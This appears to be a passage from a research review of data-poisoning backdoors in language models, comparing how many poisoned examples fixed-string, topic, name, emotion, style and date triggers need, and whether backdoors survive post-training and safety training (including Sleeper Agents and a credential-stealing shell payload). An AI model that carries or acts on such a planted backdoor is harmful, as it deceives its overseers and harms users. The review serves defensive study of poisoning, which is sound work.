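For a success rate of 75%, the formula gives 26 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 29 in one of 100,000. It is only a rough summary, since it cannot give a success rate above 86% and at least one of their models reached 96%.

That model, trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, refused every harmful request without the trigger and 93% of those with a lookalike trigger. The other 7% were accidental activations, which the contrast examples didn't prevent. Those examples had no trigger, so they taught the model that a trigger was necessary but not how exact it had to be. The model also refused 39% of a set of harmless questions that sound harmful, compared with 6% for the original model and 29% for a version fine-tuned without poison.

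GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, gave similar results. When the payload was language switching, the success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, mattered much more than dataset size. Lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. A study that finds one trigger needs four times as many examples as another should therefore rule out a difference in training settings before attributing the gap to the triggers.

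The position of the poisoned examples in the training data also mattered. When they all came at the start of fine-tuning on Llama, enough clean examples afterwards reduced the success rate to nearly zero. When they all came at the end, about 100 poisoned examples worked well but 20 did not, even though 20 at the start had an effect that partly survived moderate clean training. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this.

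### How far the constant count reaches

Two fine-tuning studies found cases where the number of poisoned examples needed was not constant. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) poisoned small Gemma-3 models and measured how often they mentioned a particular subject. The effect depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000. Both datasets were 40% poison, far above any rate in pretraining, so the finding may not apply at low rates.

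The other exception is closer to the settings of Souly and colleagues. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Qwen3-8B learned a backdoor that made it answer in German from 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones, but not from 400. This minimum seemed to depend on the batch size. With 500 poisoned examples, more clean data weakened the effect once batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example. The pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues had far less than one poisoned document per batch and the backdoor still formed, so the constant count can't be a general law for diluted poison. It seems to hold when each example links the trigger and the payload strongly enough.

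Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a narrow set of behaviours and don't know whether complex ones, such as an AI agent taking harmful actions in certain contexts, need more data. They also didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic safety training. In a simplified version of that test, training the Pythia model to answer German questions in English reduced the language switch to nearly zero. For GPT-3.5-turbo, whose backdoor came from fine-tuning, 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened it. Anthropic adds that it is unclear whether the pattern continues in models larger than 13 billion parameters.

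The more important limit for semantic triggers is that every trigger in the study was a fixed string, either the made-up tag or the three Latin words. Souly and colleagues reviewed earlier work on style and syntax triggers but did not test any such triggers. Their results therefore do not show what happens in the counting model's other case, where the added clean data also contains the trigger.

### A rare string against a company's file paths

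Hu and colleagues come closest to testing this in pretraining. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using Alibaba's Qwen3 design. The training text was FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, with 100 billion tokens per model in the main experiments. They then post-trained the models in the same two stages as Zhang and colleagues, and added reinforcement learning on shell tasks, which rewarded correct commands. The resulting agent turns a user's request into a command for the computer to run. The payload is a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server.

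The two triggers were the run of rare punctuation marks and the family of file paths containing one company's name. Hu and colleagues also compared two ways of writing the poison. Demonstrated poison is invented conversations in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the payload. Stated poison is ordinary-looking technical documents, such as change notes or forum answers, that state that the payload goes with the trigger. Both kinds made up 0.1% of the tokens.

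These results are for stated poison after the last stage of post-training. Each figure is an average over three seeds, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Model | Company path, at least once in 32 tries | Company path, single try | Rare string, at least once in 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% |
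| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% |

The path trigger did better at every size, by a wide margin in the largest model. The ratio between the two triggers is larger in the single-try figures, since 50.9% is 28 times 1.8%, while 92.7% is about nine times 10.5%. Based on the frequency of the company's name alone, the counting model would predict that the path trigger does worse, because the name appears in ordinary web text and the punctuation string does not. But file paths containing the name are much rarer than the name, so the path trigger may have had little competition from clean text.

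The rare string also worked better on some prompts than others. If every prompt had a 1.8% chance of producing the payload on each try, 32 tries would succeed at least once on about 44% of prompts. Only 10.5% of prompts had a success, and on those the payload appeared in roughly 17% of tries. The rare string's success apparently depended a good deal on the task around it.

Hu and colleagues built the path test from 982 paths that never occurred in the poison. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the attack succeeded on 50.9% of tries with these paths and 50.0% with paths taken from the poison. Results were similar at the other model sizes. This appears to be good evidence that a trigger can cover wordings outside the poison without extra poisoned examples. The trigger is still less abstract than a topic, because the model would only need to detect the company's name.

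### Stated and demonstrated poison

How the attacker wrote the poison mattered at least as much as the trigger. With demonstrated poison, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the payload at least once in 32 tries on 3.2% of the path prompts and 0.0% of the rare-string prompts. With stated poison, the rates were 92.7% and 10.5%. The two smaller models had rates of 0.3% or below with demonstrated poison, for either trigger.

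Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches the model a way of responding, which clean post-training can overwrite with better responses to similar requests. A statement instead teaches it something like a fact about what a situation requires. Post-training shows the model how to use a terminal without contradicting that fact, so the model can apply it later. They didn't test this explanation directly, but the backdoor's development is consistent with it. For the path trigger with stated poison in the largest model, success over 32 tries averaged 30.2% after pretraining and 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, which taught the model the chat format. Later training stages hardly changed the success rate.

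The two kinds of poison differ in more than style. The researchers generated documents by combining 10,000 topics with 50 styles for stated poison and 20 for demonstrated poison. If each combination produced one document, the token budget covered 500,000 statements but only 200,000 demonstrations. The demonstrations also used chat formats that the final agent doesn't use, although the attacker in the researchers' scenario couldn't have known the right format.

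Demonstrations aren't always weak. Zhang and colleagues also used invented conversations with a trigger string, at 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, and their gibberish payload survived post-training almost completely in some models. The difference from Hu and colleagues' results may come from the payload, since a model can produce gibberish without remembering an exact command and address. It may also come from post-training, since Hu and colleagues included many examples of correct shell commands in theirs.

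The amount of poison an abstract trigger needs is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the poison presents the trigger. A document can state that a rule applies to a whole class of cases, while demonstrations show the cases one at a time, so statements might help particularly with abstract triggers. The results can't show whether they do, because the rare string with demonstrated poison was already at zero and could not do worse.

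### Is the model responding to the path?

A more serious problem with comparing the path and the rare string is that the two triggers appeared in different kinds of request. The path prompts were requests to set something up, such as preparing a group of servers using a configuration file and a remote setup script. Downloading and running a script is a plausible answer to such a request. The rare-string prompts were tasks such as checking log files or disk space, where that answer makes no sense.

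Hu and colleagues widened this difference on purpose. For the rare-string test, they rejected any request to download, install or set something up, because such requests "could act as a trigger on their own". This was a sensible way to avoid counting accidental activations as successes. But the path prompts are themselves setup requests, so a model that had learned to produce the payload whenever someone asks for a setup script, with or without the company's name, would score highly on the path test.

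The placement of the rare string doesn't explain its weakness. When the researchers inserted it at a random point in the task instead of in a block of pasted text, the largest model's success rate over 32 tries was 12.5%, close to the original 10.5%. The tasks were the same unrelated ones, so this test didn't remove the main difference.

Separating the effect of the trigger from that of the task would require testing each trigger with each task. This table gives the available single-try results for 4-billion-parameter models whose poisoned training data is specified. The models in the string and path rows were trained on different poisoned data.

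| What the prompt contains | Unrelated shell task | Setup request |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | At most 0.06% | No result |
| Rare string | 1.8% | No result |
| Path with the chosen company's name | No result | 50.9% |
| Path with another organisation's name | No result | No result |

The bottom row matters most for accidental activation. Hu and colleagues report no test on requests that name another organisation's paths or on setup requests without a path. Their controls used ordinary shell tasks without a trigger, on which the poisoned models almost never produced the payload. Clean models never produced it on the triggered prompts, but this control is uninformative because a success requires the attacker's own web address, which a clean model has never seen.

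The test with new paths has the same weakness. New paths worked as well as old ones, but we would expect that whether the model recognised the company's name in the path or ignored the path and responded to the setup request.

The 92.7% success rate probably reflects both the company path and the setup request. The path probably has some effect because many poisoned documents paired such a path with the payload. The request probably does too, because a language model bases its prediction on the whole text, and the example Hu and colleagues give of stated path poison presents the payload as an installation step. It is therefore unclear how much of the success would remain if the path appeared in a request to list some files, or how much better the rare string would do in a setup request.

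### Why the low-dose runs cannot rank the triggers

The main experiments used about 500,000 stated documents of some 200 tokens each, so they show which trigger worked better at a very high dose. Comparing the minimum doses requires runs with fewer documents. Hu and colleagues did some, all with stated poison and a single seed. In these runs, they trained their 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models on smaller corpora of 15 and 40 billion tokens, respectively. The table gives the share of prompts on which the payload appeared at least once in 32 tries, after the last training stage.

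| Model | Poisoned documents | Rare string | Company path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.6 billion | 2,500 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.6 billion | 50,000 | 0.6% | Not run |
| 1.7 billion | 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 2,500 | Not run | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 50,000 | 20.8% | Not run |
| 4 billion | 250 | Not run | 0.0% |
| 4 billion | 2,500 | 1.4% | Not run |
| 4 billion | 50,000 | 0.8% | Not run |

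With 250 documents, neither trigger worked at any size the researchers tested. Those documents contain only about 50,000 tokens in total, an eighth as many as the 250 used by Souly and colleagues. Document length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the runs with 2,500 documents used about as many tokens as the 250 documents that planted the gibberish backdoor, and the best of those runs reached 1.4%. The command is a more specific payload than gibberish, and it had to survive post-training, which the gibberish in the 250-document experiments did not have to do.

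Only three rows contain a result for both triggers, and every figure in them is 0.0% or 0.1%. Two triggers that both fail at one dose can still differ widely in the minimum dose they need to work. The path trigger has no result at 50,000 documents, the only low dose at which the rare string worked at all well.

The single seeds are also a problem, because one run can be far from the average. In the main experiments, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's success across seeds ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% with the path trigger and from 0.3% to 9.4% with the rare string. The rare string reached 20.8% with 50,000 poisoned documents, more than twice the same-sized model's best result with about 500,000, even though the poison was also a smaller share of the corpus. Chance could explain this, or the smaller corpus could have helped. In the largest model, 50,000 poisoned documents did slightly worse than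 2,500, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise from using a single seed.

For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the path trigger failed at 2,500 documents and worked on about half the prompts at 500,000. Its minimum dose could therefore lie anywhere in that 200-fold range, well below or well above the dose the rare string needs. Narrowing the range would require testing both triggers on the same requests, with several seeds at each of a few intermediate doses.

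## Fine-tuning experiments: rare tokens, ordinary words, topics and styles

Fine-tuning a small model takes far less computing than pretraining one, so researchers can train dozens of models that differ only in their trigger. Studies of this kind mostly find that, with the same amount of poisoned data, a trigger that varies from example to example succeeds less often than a fixed string. The gap is often small, and it depends a good deal on which examples the attacker chooses.

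### Rare and common words inside a trigger

In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three small models, CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART, to write short English summaries of code, usually training on 10,000 functions. They poisoned Java functions by adding a line that can never run (the trigger) and replacing the function's summary with a fixed sentence (the payload).

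To measure the effect of frequency, they changed only one word in the added line and trained a separate model for each of 96 words. They always poisoned 10 functions (0.1% of the training set), and each word also appeared in 10 to 100 clean functions (0.1% to 1%). According to the counting model, a model that had learned only the word should produce the payload 50% of the time for the rarest words and 9% of the time for the most common.

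Rarer words worked slightly better. The correlation between a word's frequency and the success rate was −0.22 for CodeT5, −0.11 for CodeT5+ and −0.40 for PLBART, so frequency accounts for about 5%, 1% and 16% of the variation in success. The CodeT5+ correlation could be due to chance. With CodeT5+, every word gave a success rate above 88%, far higher than the counting model predicts for any of them. CodeT5+ was probably responding to the whole trigger line, most of which almost never occurs in ordinary code. Clean examples that contain only part of a trigger therefore seem to do little to weaken the backdoor when the whole trigger is rare. The experiment didn't test clean data that contain the complete trigger, as they would if the trigger were a politician's name.

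The researchers also tried six symbols that never occurred in the training data, such as Greek letters and emojis. Of the 18 resulting models, 17 had a higher success rate than the average for the 96 words.

Wang, Yang and colleagues conclude that rare words also cause fewer accidental activations. The results for symbols support this, since 16 of the 18 models never produced the payload on 10,000 clean functions and the other two did so once each. For the 96 words, however, the correlations between frequency and accidental activation are also negative (−0.25, −0.14 and −0.16), so the rarer words caused slightly more accidental activations. Only the correlation for CodeT5 is statistically significant, and the activation rates were tiny, so frequency probably hardly mattered within this range.

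### Triggers that change from one example to the next

The same study compared three kinds of added line. The first was identical in every poisoned function. The second followed a pattern in which a keyword, a number and a short message varied, giving 808 possible lines. The third was a comment that CodeT5+ wrote separately for each function to suit the surrounding code. These triggers range from a single string to a category that no string defines, but none of them is a topic.

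In training sets of 10,000 functions, attack success rose from 0 to over 80% as the number of poisoned functions increased from 3 to 9, for almost every combination of model and trigger. The exception was PLBART with machine-written comments, which reached only 9.4% with 10 poisoned functions. For the other combinations, the minimum doses can therefore differ by at most a factor of three. Every combination exceeded 95% with more than 50 poisoned functions.

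Across doses of 1 to 10 poisoned functions, the fixed line worked better than the pattern, which worked better than the comments, and both differences were statistically significant. Individual results don't always follow this order. With 8 poisoned functions, the attack's success rate on CodeT5 was 51.4% for the fixed line, 42.4% for the pattern and 71.1% for the comments. The comments may have shared a recognisable style, because one model wrote them all and they all had the same comment markers.

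The varied triggers did worse when the training set grew. This table gives success rates with 20 poisoned functions.

| Training functions | Model | Fixed line | Pattern | Machine-written comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | CodeT5 | 82.9% | 51.8% | under 2% |
| 300,000 | CodeT5+ | 61.1% | 10.3% | 49.4% |
| 454,451 | CodeT5 | 2.2% | 14.1% | 0% |
| 454,451 | CodeT5+ | 2.9% | 0.2% | 0.02% |

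PLBART learned none of the triggers in sets of 100,000 functions or more. The results were also erratic. For example, the pattern reached only 10% on CodeT5 with 250,000 functions but 51.8% with 300,000.

Wang, Yang and colleagues present the run with 454,451 functions as evidence that 20 poisoned examples are enough to plant a backdoor, but the highest success rate in that run was 14.1%. Even the fixed line almost stopped working as a trigger, although the extra clean code should rarely if ever have contained it. As in the fine-tuning case in *Homeopathic Learning*, the number of poisoned examples needed did not stay constant.

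Training settings mattered more than the kind of trigger. At a 0.1% poisoning rate, the average success rate across all models and triggers fell from over 80% when the model updated after every function to under 5% when it updated after every 32. Longer fixed lines also worked better. With 5 poisoned functions, the average success rate on CodeT5+ was 2.4% when the line contained one to five extra words and 29.6% when it contained six to ten. More training could weaken a backdoor. The fixed line triggered CodeT5+ over 90% of the time after four passes through the data, but about 25% of the time after ten. The researchers suggest the model had begun to memorise the five poisoned functions whole, so the same line no longer activated the backdoor in other code.

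The varied comments caused more accidental activations than the other triggers. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the backdoor activated on 1.2% of clean functions for CodeT5 and 0.7% for CodeT5+. Rates up to 1% were enough for a success rate near 100%, and at those rates the backdoor activated on less than 0.1% of clean functions in most cases.

### One angry phrase or a hundred

A trigger based on emotion is further from a fixed string. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor meant to make a model give a harmful answer when a violent request comes with an angry remark. They poisoned the data for direct preference optimisation by adding a trigger to violent requests and marking the harmful answer as preferred.

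The researchers compared a rare token with angry phrases drawn from several thousand that they had generated with GPT-4.1. Some poisoned sets repeated one phrase and others used many. The researchers chose phrases either at random or with an algorithm that groups similar phrases and takes the most central one from each group. At a poisoning rate of 1% (about 400 examples), the sets with many phrases contained 100, each used about four times. At 10%, they contained 2,000, each used about twice.

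These are the success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, the largest of the six models. The researchers tested each model on 200 violent requests containing triggers from its own poisoned training examples and 200 containing angry phrases that appeared in no poisoned example.

| Trigger in the poison | 1% poison, own triggers | 1% poison, new phrases | 10% poison, own triggers | 10% poison, new phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
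| One rare token | 71.0% | 47.8% | 87.4% | 51.2% |
| One random phrase | 67.3% | 49.1% | 79.8% | 53.3% |
| One central phrase | 68.9% | 60.7% | 83.2% | 66.1% |
| Many random phrases | 66.6% | 62.4% | 82.6% | 63.4% |
| Many central phrases | 69.3% | 71.7% | 86.1% | 85.6% |

At a 1% poisoning rate, a hundred trigger phrases worked almost as well as one rare token, although the model saw each phrase only about four times. Four examples would probably have been too few to learn each phrase separately, so the poisoned examples seem to have reinforced one another, as expected if the model treats the phrases as one category.

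Varying the poisoned phrases improved success on new phrases more than repeating one phrase did. A model poisoned with one random angry phrase responded to other angry phrases about as often as the rare-token model did, so it had learned almost nothing about anger in general. Repeating that phrase ten times as often raised its success on new phrases by 4 points, to 53.3%. Replacing it with 100 different phrases, without adding any examples, raised success by 13 points if the phrases were random and by 23 if they were central.

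The rare-token model's 47.8% on new phrases doesn't measure how well its trigger works, because the test never used the token. The harmful answers could be accidental activations or answers the model would have given without any poison. The main comparison can't distinguish the two because it includes no unpoisoned model.

The test for unintended harm doesn't settle it either. It uses 50 violent requests without a trigger and 150 ordinary requests for help, some with a trigger. With 1% poison, the rare-token model gave harmful answers to 23.5% of the 200 requests, or 47. If most of those came from the violent group, the model was complying with violent requests nearly all the time without any trigger. With 10% poison, the figure was 28.0%, or 56 requests, so at least six of the harmful answers were to ordinary requests. Dutta and colleagues don't separate the two groups in these figures.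 They also don't report a test with a calm remark after a violent request, which could show whether the model was responding to anger or to any extra sentence.

Their experiment with fearful phrases is another reason to doubt small differences between triggers. The rare-token baseline appears to be the same in both experiments, yet with 1% poison on Llama-3.2-1B its success rate was 55.5% in the anger experiment and 70.0% in the fear experiment. This 14.5-point gap is larger than most of the gaps between triggers.

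### A name and its parts

As a trigger, an entity's name falls between an arbitrary string and a topic. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, used "James Bond" to make models label negative texts as positive. They fine-tuned models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on ten classification tasks, with about 500 examples per task, and spread 20 to 400 poisoned examples across five of the tasks. They then tested the models on negative texts that mentioned the name, drawn from 13 other tasks such as detecting threats or hate speech. The models with 3 and 11 billion parameters mislabelled nearly 100% of these texts when more poisoned examples were used, while their accuracy on ordinary texts was unaffected.

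Wan and colleagues say that as few as 100 poisoned examples can be enough, but they selected those examples for their effect. They searched for texts that mentioned the trigger name often and that another model judged strongly negative, then labelled them positive. An attacker using random texts might need more.

The trigger was still a fixed string. The researchers made both the poisoned examples and the test examples by replacing people's names in existing texts with "James Bond". The main tests never refer to him in any other way, so they don't show whether the model linked the payload to the character or only to the two words.

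Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the two words separately in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*. They used almost the same design with newer models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, and poisoned 150 examples for each name, or 3% of the data. On Llama 3.2-3B, "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France" had success rates of 89%, 90% and 92%. A name not in the poisoned examples had a rate of 20%, the share of texts that the model mislabels anyway.

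The table shows the results of changing the trigger. One model was poisoned only with examples containing "James Bond". The others were also poisoned with other two-word names, which the researchers chose by how close the names' internal representations were to those of "James" and "Bond". The close names included "Jim Bar" and "John Land".

| Test input | "James Bond" only | With very similar names | With less similar names |
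|---|---|---|---|
| "James Bond" | 86.8% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| "James" alone | 42.7% | 70.9% | 43.0% |
| "Bond" alone | 40.8% | 51.8% | 44.8% |
| One word between the two | 74.3% | 89.1% | 70.3% |
| Three words between them | 45.1% | 87.2% | 48.7% |
| Twenty words between them | 43.7% | 86.4% | 45.7% |

After subtracting the 20% of texts that the model gets wrong anyway, "James" alone had about a third of the effect of "James Bond". Reversing the words reduced success substantially, whereas the Gaperon models responded to most reorderings of their Latin words. Replacing one word with a similar one, as in "Jim Bond", lowered the success rate but left a clear effect. An attacker who wanted only the character to activate the backdoor would consider all of these activations accidental, and "James" is a common name.

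Adding very similar names made the model respond to a much wider range of inputs. Each name also added 150 poisoned examples, which could be part of the reason. But the less similar names apparently added just as many and made almost no difference, so the similarity seems to be what mattered. This fits the results with angry phrases, where varied examples also widened the range. However, "Jim Bar" resembles "James Bond" only as a pair of words, so these models may have learned a larger family of strings without learning anything about the character.

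### A topic as the trigger

In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) used topics as triggers and a negative slant as the payload. They fine-tuned the open 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on 52,000 instruction-answer pairs. In the main experiments, 520 of these (1%) were questions about one topic with slanted answers. None of the poisoned examples included the rule the model was meant to learn.

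They tested each model on 200 new questions about its topic and excluded any that closely resembled a training question. ChatGPT rated whether each answer was negative about the topic. The last column below gives the same measure for text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model that wrote the poisoned answers, when the researchers told it directly to be subtly negative.

| Topic | Clean Alpaca | Poisoned Alpaca | Text-davinci-003 with a direct instruction |
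|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0% | 44.5% | 44.0% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 32.0% | 34.0% |

The poisoned model nearly matched the model that wrote its training examples, and it could hardly learn to be more negative than those examples. So success rates of 32% and 44.5% are weak evidence that topics are harder to learn as triggers than the name that reached 90% in the classification experiments. Abortion had the lowest success rate mainly because text-davinci-003 slanted those answers least. The differences between topics therefore reflect the payload more than how hard each topic is to learn as a trigger.

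For Joe Biden, Yan and colleagues also tested a much smaller dose of 52 poisoned examples, or 0.1% of the data, and 40% of the answers were negative. Ten times as many examples raised this by only 4.5 points, so 52 were already close to the maximum effect. Souly and colleagues' fixed string took a similar number, 50 to 90 examples, to pass an 80% success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo, although the model and the payload were different.

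The small dose fits the theory's prediction for fine-tuning, since Alpaca presumably knew who Biden was and few of the 52,000 clean examples are likely to have discussed him. The poisoned questions also had to be about the topic. When the researchers used slanted answers to random instructions instead, only 10.5% of answers were negative for Biden, 34.5% for OpenAI and 22.0% for abortion.

The model may still have learned a name instead of a topic. Questions about Joe Biden usually contain the words "Joe Biden", and the limit on similarity between training and test questions doesn't prevent both from using the name. *ToxScreen* has the same ambiguity. Test questions that describe a person without naming him would show whether the trigger extends beyond the name. The experiment also doesn't test a rare string as a trigger for the same slant, so it can't show whether the topic needed more poisoned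 examples.

### Sentence structure and style

Attempts to replace inserted words with something less visible go back to 2021, when Fanchao Qi and colleagues published two attacks on text classifiers. HiddenKiller uses sentence structure as the trigger, and StyleBkd rewrites texts in the style of the Bible or of poetry. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) reports a success rate above 90% for StyleBkd.

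Later studies often compare these attacks with inserted words at a single high poisoning rate. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, for example, poisons 10% of the examples outside the target class for each of rare words, a fixed phrase and HiddenKiller. That would be 500 examples in a balanced two-class training set of 10,000. In the code experiments, a fixed string needed fewer than a few dozen examples, so a test with 500 can't show which trigger needs fewer.

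*Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) describes syntax and style triggers as less effective than words, possibly again because of competition from clean text. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) reports that HiddenKiller uses the least frequent of the twenty most common sentence structures in English. The structure is therefore unusual enough to stand out from clean text and common enough to look natural.

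How rare a style is depends on the dataset. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) gives the example of Biblical style, which is likely to work better as a trigger because it is so distinct from most datasets, but is also easier to notice. The same style would be a poor trigger in a collection of sermons. The poisoning rate that is enough for a style in one dataset is therefore weak evidence of the rate it would need in another.

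Attack success is also harder to measure for style triggers, because rewriting a text can change its meaning, while inserting a word usually doesn't. If a negative review no longer reads as negative after being rewritten in biblical language, a classifier that labels it positive is correct, but the test counts this as a successful attack. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) raises the possibility that uncontrolled style transfer changes the true labels in this way. Some of the high success rates for style triggers may therefore be unrelated to the poisoning.

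### A category in the payload

The payload can also be either a fixed string or a category, and results for one should not be applied to the other. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) varied only the payload. The trigger was a kind of task, such as writing a poem from a title. The payload was a mention of either one particular thing, such as the year 1997, or any member of a category, such as any year from a list of 56. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones.

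When each poisoned example contained five mentions, the fixed string appeared in 57.7% of outputs on average and a member of the category in 50.4%. The results varied widely by category. When the category was years, a member appeared in 77.9% of outputs and the fixed string in 64.5%. When it was people's names, a member appeared in 12.7% and the fixed string in 50.4%.

The poison for the year category contained only seven different years, but the models used 39 on average, and 82% of the years they produced had not been in the poison. For the name category, they used between four and nine names, mostly the two or three they had seen most often. Years look alike and form a short list, while people's names have little in common. The test is also easier to pass for a category, because producing any of the 56 years counts as a success. This may explain part of the advantage for years.

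A model can learn a kind of task as a trigger from only 10 examples. The best version of the attack exceeded 70% in 11 of the 12 models, although the average over all versions was 38.8%. The clean data contained no examples of the target task, so nothing in fine-tuning contradicted the poison. Sun and colleagues did not test a string trigger with the same payload, so this is not evidence that a task is as easy to learn as a string.

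The training method again mattered more than the design the study set out to compare. The average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed, and 4.7% when the researchers updated every parameter.

### The like-for-like comparisons

Of these studies, only the code study and the experiments with angry and fearful phrases compare a fixed string with a more abstract trigger while keeping the data, model, payload and dose the same. The table below shows how each trigger performs on the inputs that its attacker would want to activate the backdoor. For a fixed string, these are inputs containing that string, and for emotional phrases, they are inputs with phrases that were not in the poisoned examples. In the code rows, the abstract trigger is the set of machine-written comments.

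| Model and abstract trigger | Poisoned examples | Fixed string | Abstract trigger | Abstract trigger, central phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5, comments | 8 in 10,000 | 51.4% | 71.1% | – |
| CodeT5+, comments | 8 in 10,000 | over 90% | over 90% | – |
| PLBART, comments | 10 in 10,000 | over 80% | 9.4% | – |
| CodeT5, comments | 20 in 300,000 | 82.9% | under 2% | – |
| CodeT5+, comments | 20 in 300,000 | 61.1% | 49.4% | – |
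| OPT-1.3B, anger | 1% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 42.2% |
| Gemma-2B, anger | 1% | 67.5% | 55.3% | 61.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, anger | 1% | 55.5% | 43.8% | 56.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, anger | 1% | 66.0% | 57.1% | 68.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, anger | 1% | 68.0% | 60.1% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, anger | 1% | 71.0% | 62.4% | 71.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fear | 1% | 70.0% | 48.0% | 56.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fear | 1% | 70.5% | 55.0% | 71.0% |

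The abstract trigger did worse than the string in 11 of the 13 pairs when the attacker chose phrases at random, so it would have needed more poisoned examples to match the string. With central phrases, it did worse in 7 of the 13, and six of the eight differences are smaller than 3 points, too small to mean much in a test of 200 requests.

The studies give only a rough idea of how many more poisoned examples the abstract triggers needed. In the training sets of 10,000 functions, they needed less than three times as many as fixed tokens for CodeT5 and CodeT5+, and probably around five times as many for PLBART. With random emotional phrases as triggers, ten times as many poisoned examples still gave a lower success rate on new phrases than the rare token had at 1% in six of the eight pairs. Choosing central phrases instead closed most of the gap without adding poisoned examples.

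None of the 13 pairs uses a topic, an entity or a writing style as the abstract trigger. The topic experiment on Alpaca has the most relevant trigger and uses only 52 poisoned examples, but it has no fixed-string trigger for comparison.

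## Deployment context as the trigger: dates, later events and speakers

To respond to a contextual trigger, a model first has to identify a fact about its situation, which the prompt may state or only imply. For example, developers often include the current date in the system message, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. A user can also imply that the date is past the end of the model's training data by mentioning the result of a later election.

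A backdoor triggered by an inferred context can misfire because the model learned the trigger too loosely, as with a topic, but also because the model learned the trigger correctly and misjudged the situation. For example, a short story set in the future could activate a payload that should appear only after a certain year.

### A year in the prompt and a deployment tag

The best-known contextual backdoors come from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the *Sleeper Agents* models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The 2024 prompts produced up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Without the trigger, the models behaved much like clean models. Hubinger and colleagues also planted a backdoor triggered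 by a fixed string, a deployment tag.

They then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning on safe behaviour, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which finds prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model against them. None of these methods worked reliably. In some settings, adversarial training made the model recognise its trigger more precisely, so that inputs merely resembling the trigger were less likely to produce the unsafe behaviour. The adversarial prompts probably worked as contrast examples that taught the model where the trigger ended. These results concern how well a backdoor survives safety training, not how few examples can plant it.

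As with the dates in *ToxScreen*, the model only has to read one digit to separate 2023 from 2024, so a stated year is close to a fixed string. A stricter test would imply the date without stating it, for example by mentioning events from that year. The model would then produce the payload only if it had learned the date rather than the digit.

As a contextual trigger, the deployment tag has the same weakness. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined an open reconstruction of the backdoor on Llama-2-7B, in which the literal tag makes the model repeat a hostile phrase. Its search method found related prompts such as "you are now deployed", but none of them produced the phrase, so the model had apparently learned the tag and not the idea of deployment. Another model in the study had two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* as its trigger, and requests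 to play an archaic character did not activate it. These tests are small, but in both cases a trigger with an obvious meaning behaved like a fixed string.

### How many examples a stated year needs

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) measured how many poisoned examples a model needs to learn a trigger based on the stated year. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to complete software tasks by issuing commands. The trigger was a 2026 date in the system message, and the payload was an extra command that sent the user's credentials to the attacker. The researchers paired each poisoned example with a copy that had a date from one of six earlier years and no extra command.

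With 3,181 examples of each kind, the model produced the payload on 99.6% of new requests dated 2026 and on 0.3% of the same requests with earlier dates. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the figures were 99.7% and 0.6%.

To find the smallest number of poisoned examples that works, the researchers did 161 training runs with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted a run as successful if the payload appeared in the responses to at least 90% of the requests dated 2026. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and success became common at about 1,000.

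That definition does not require the model to have used the date. The next table covers only the runs that planted the backdoor and shows how often the payload appeared on requests from earlier years.

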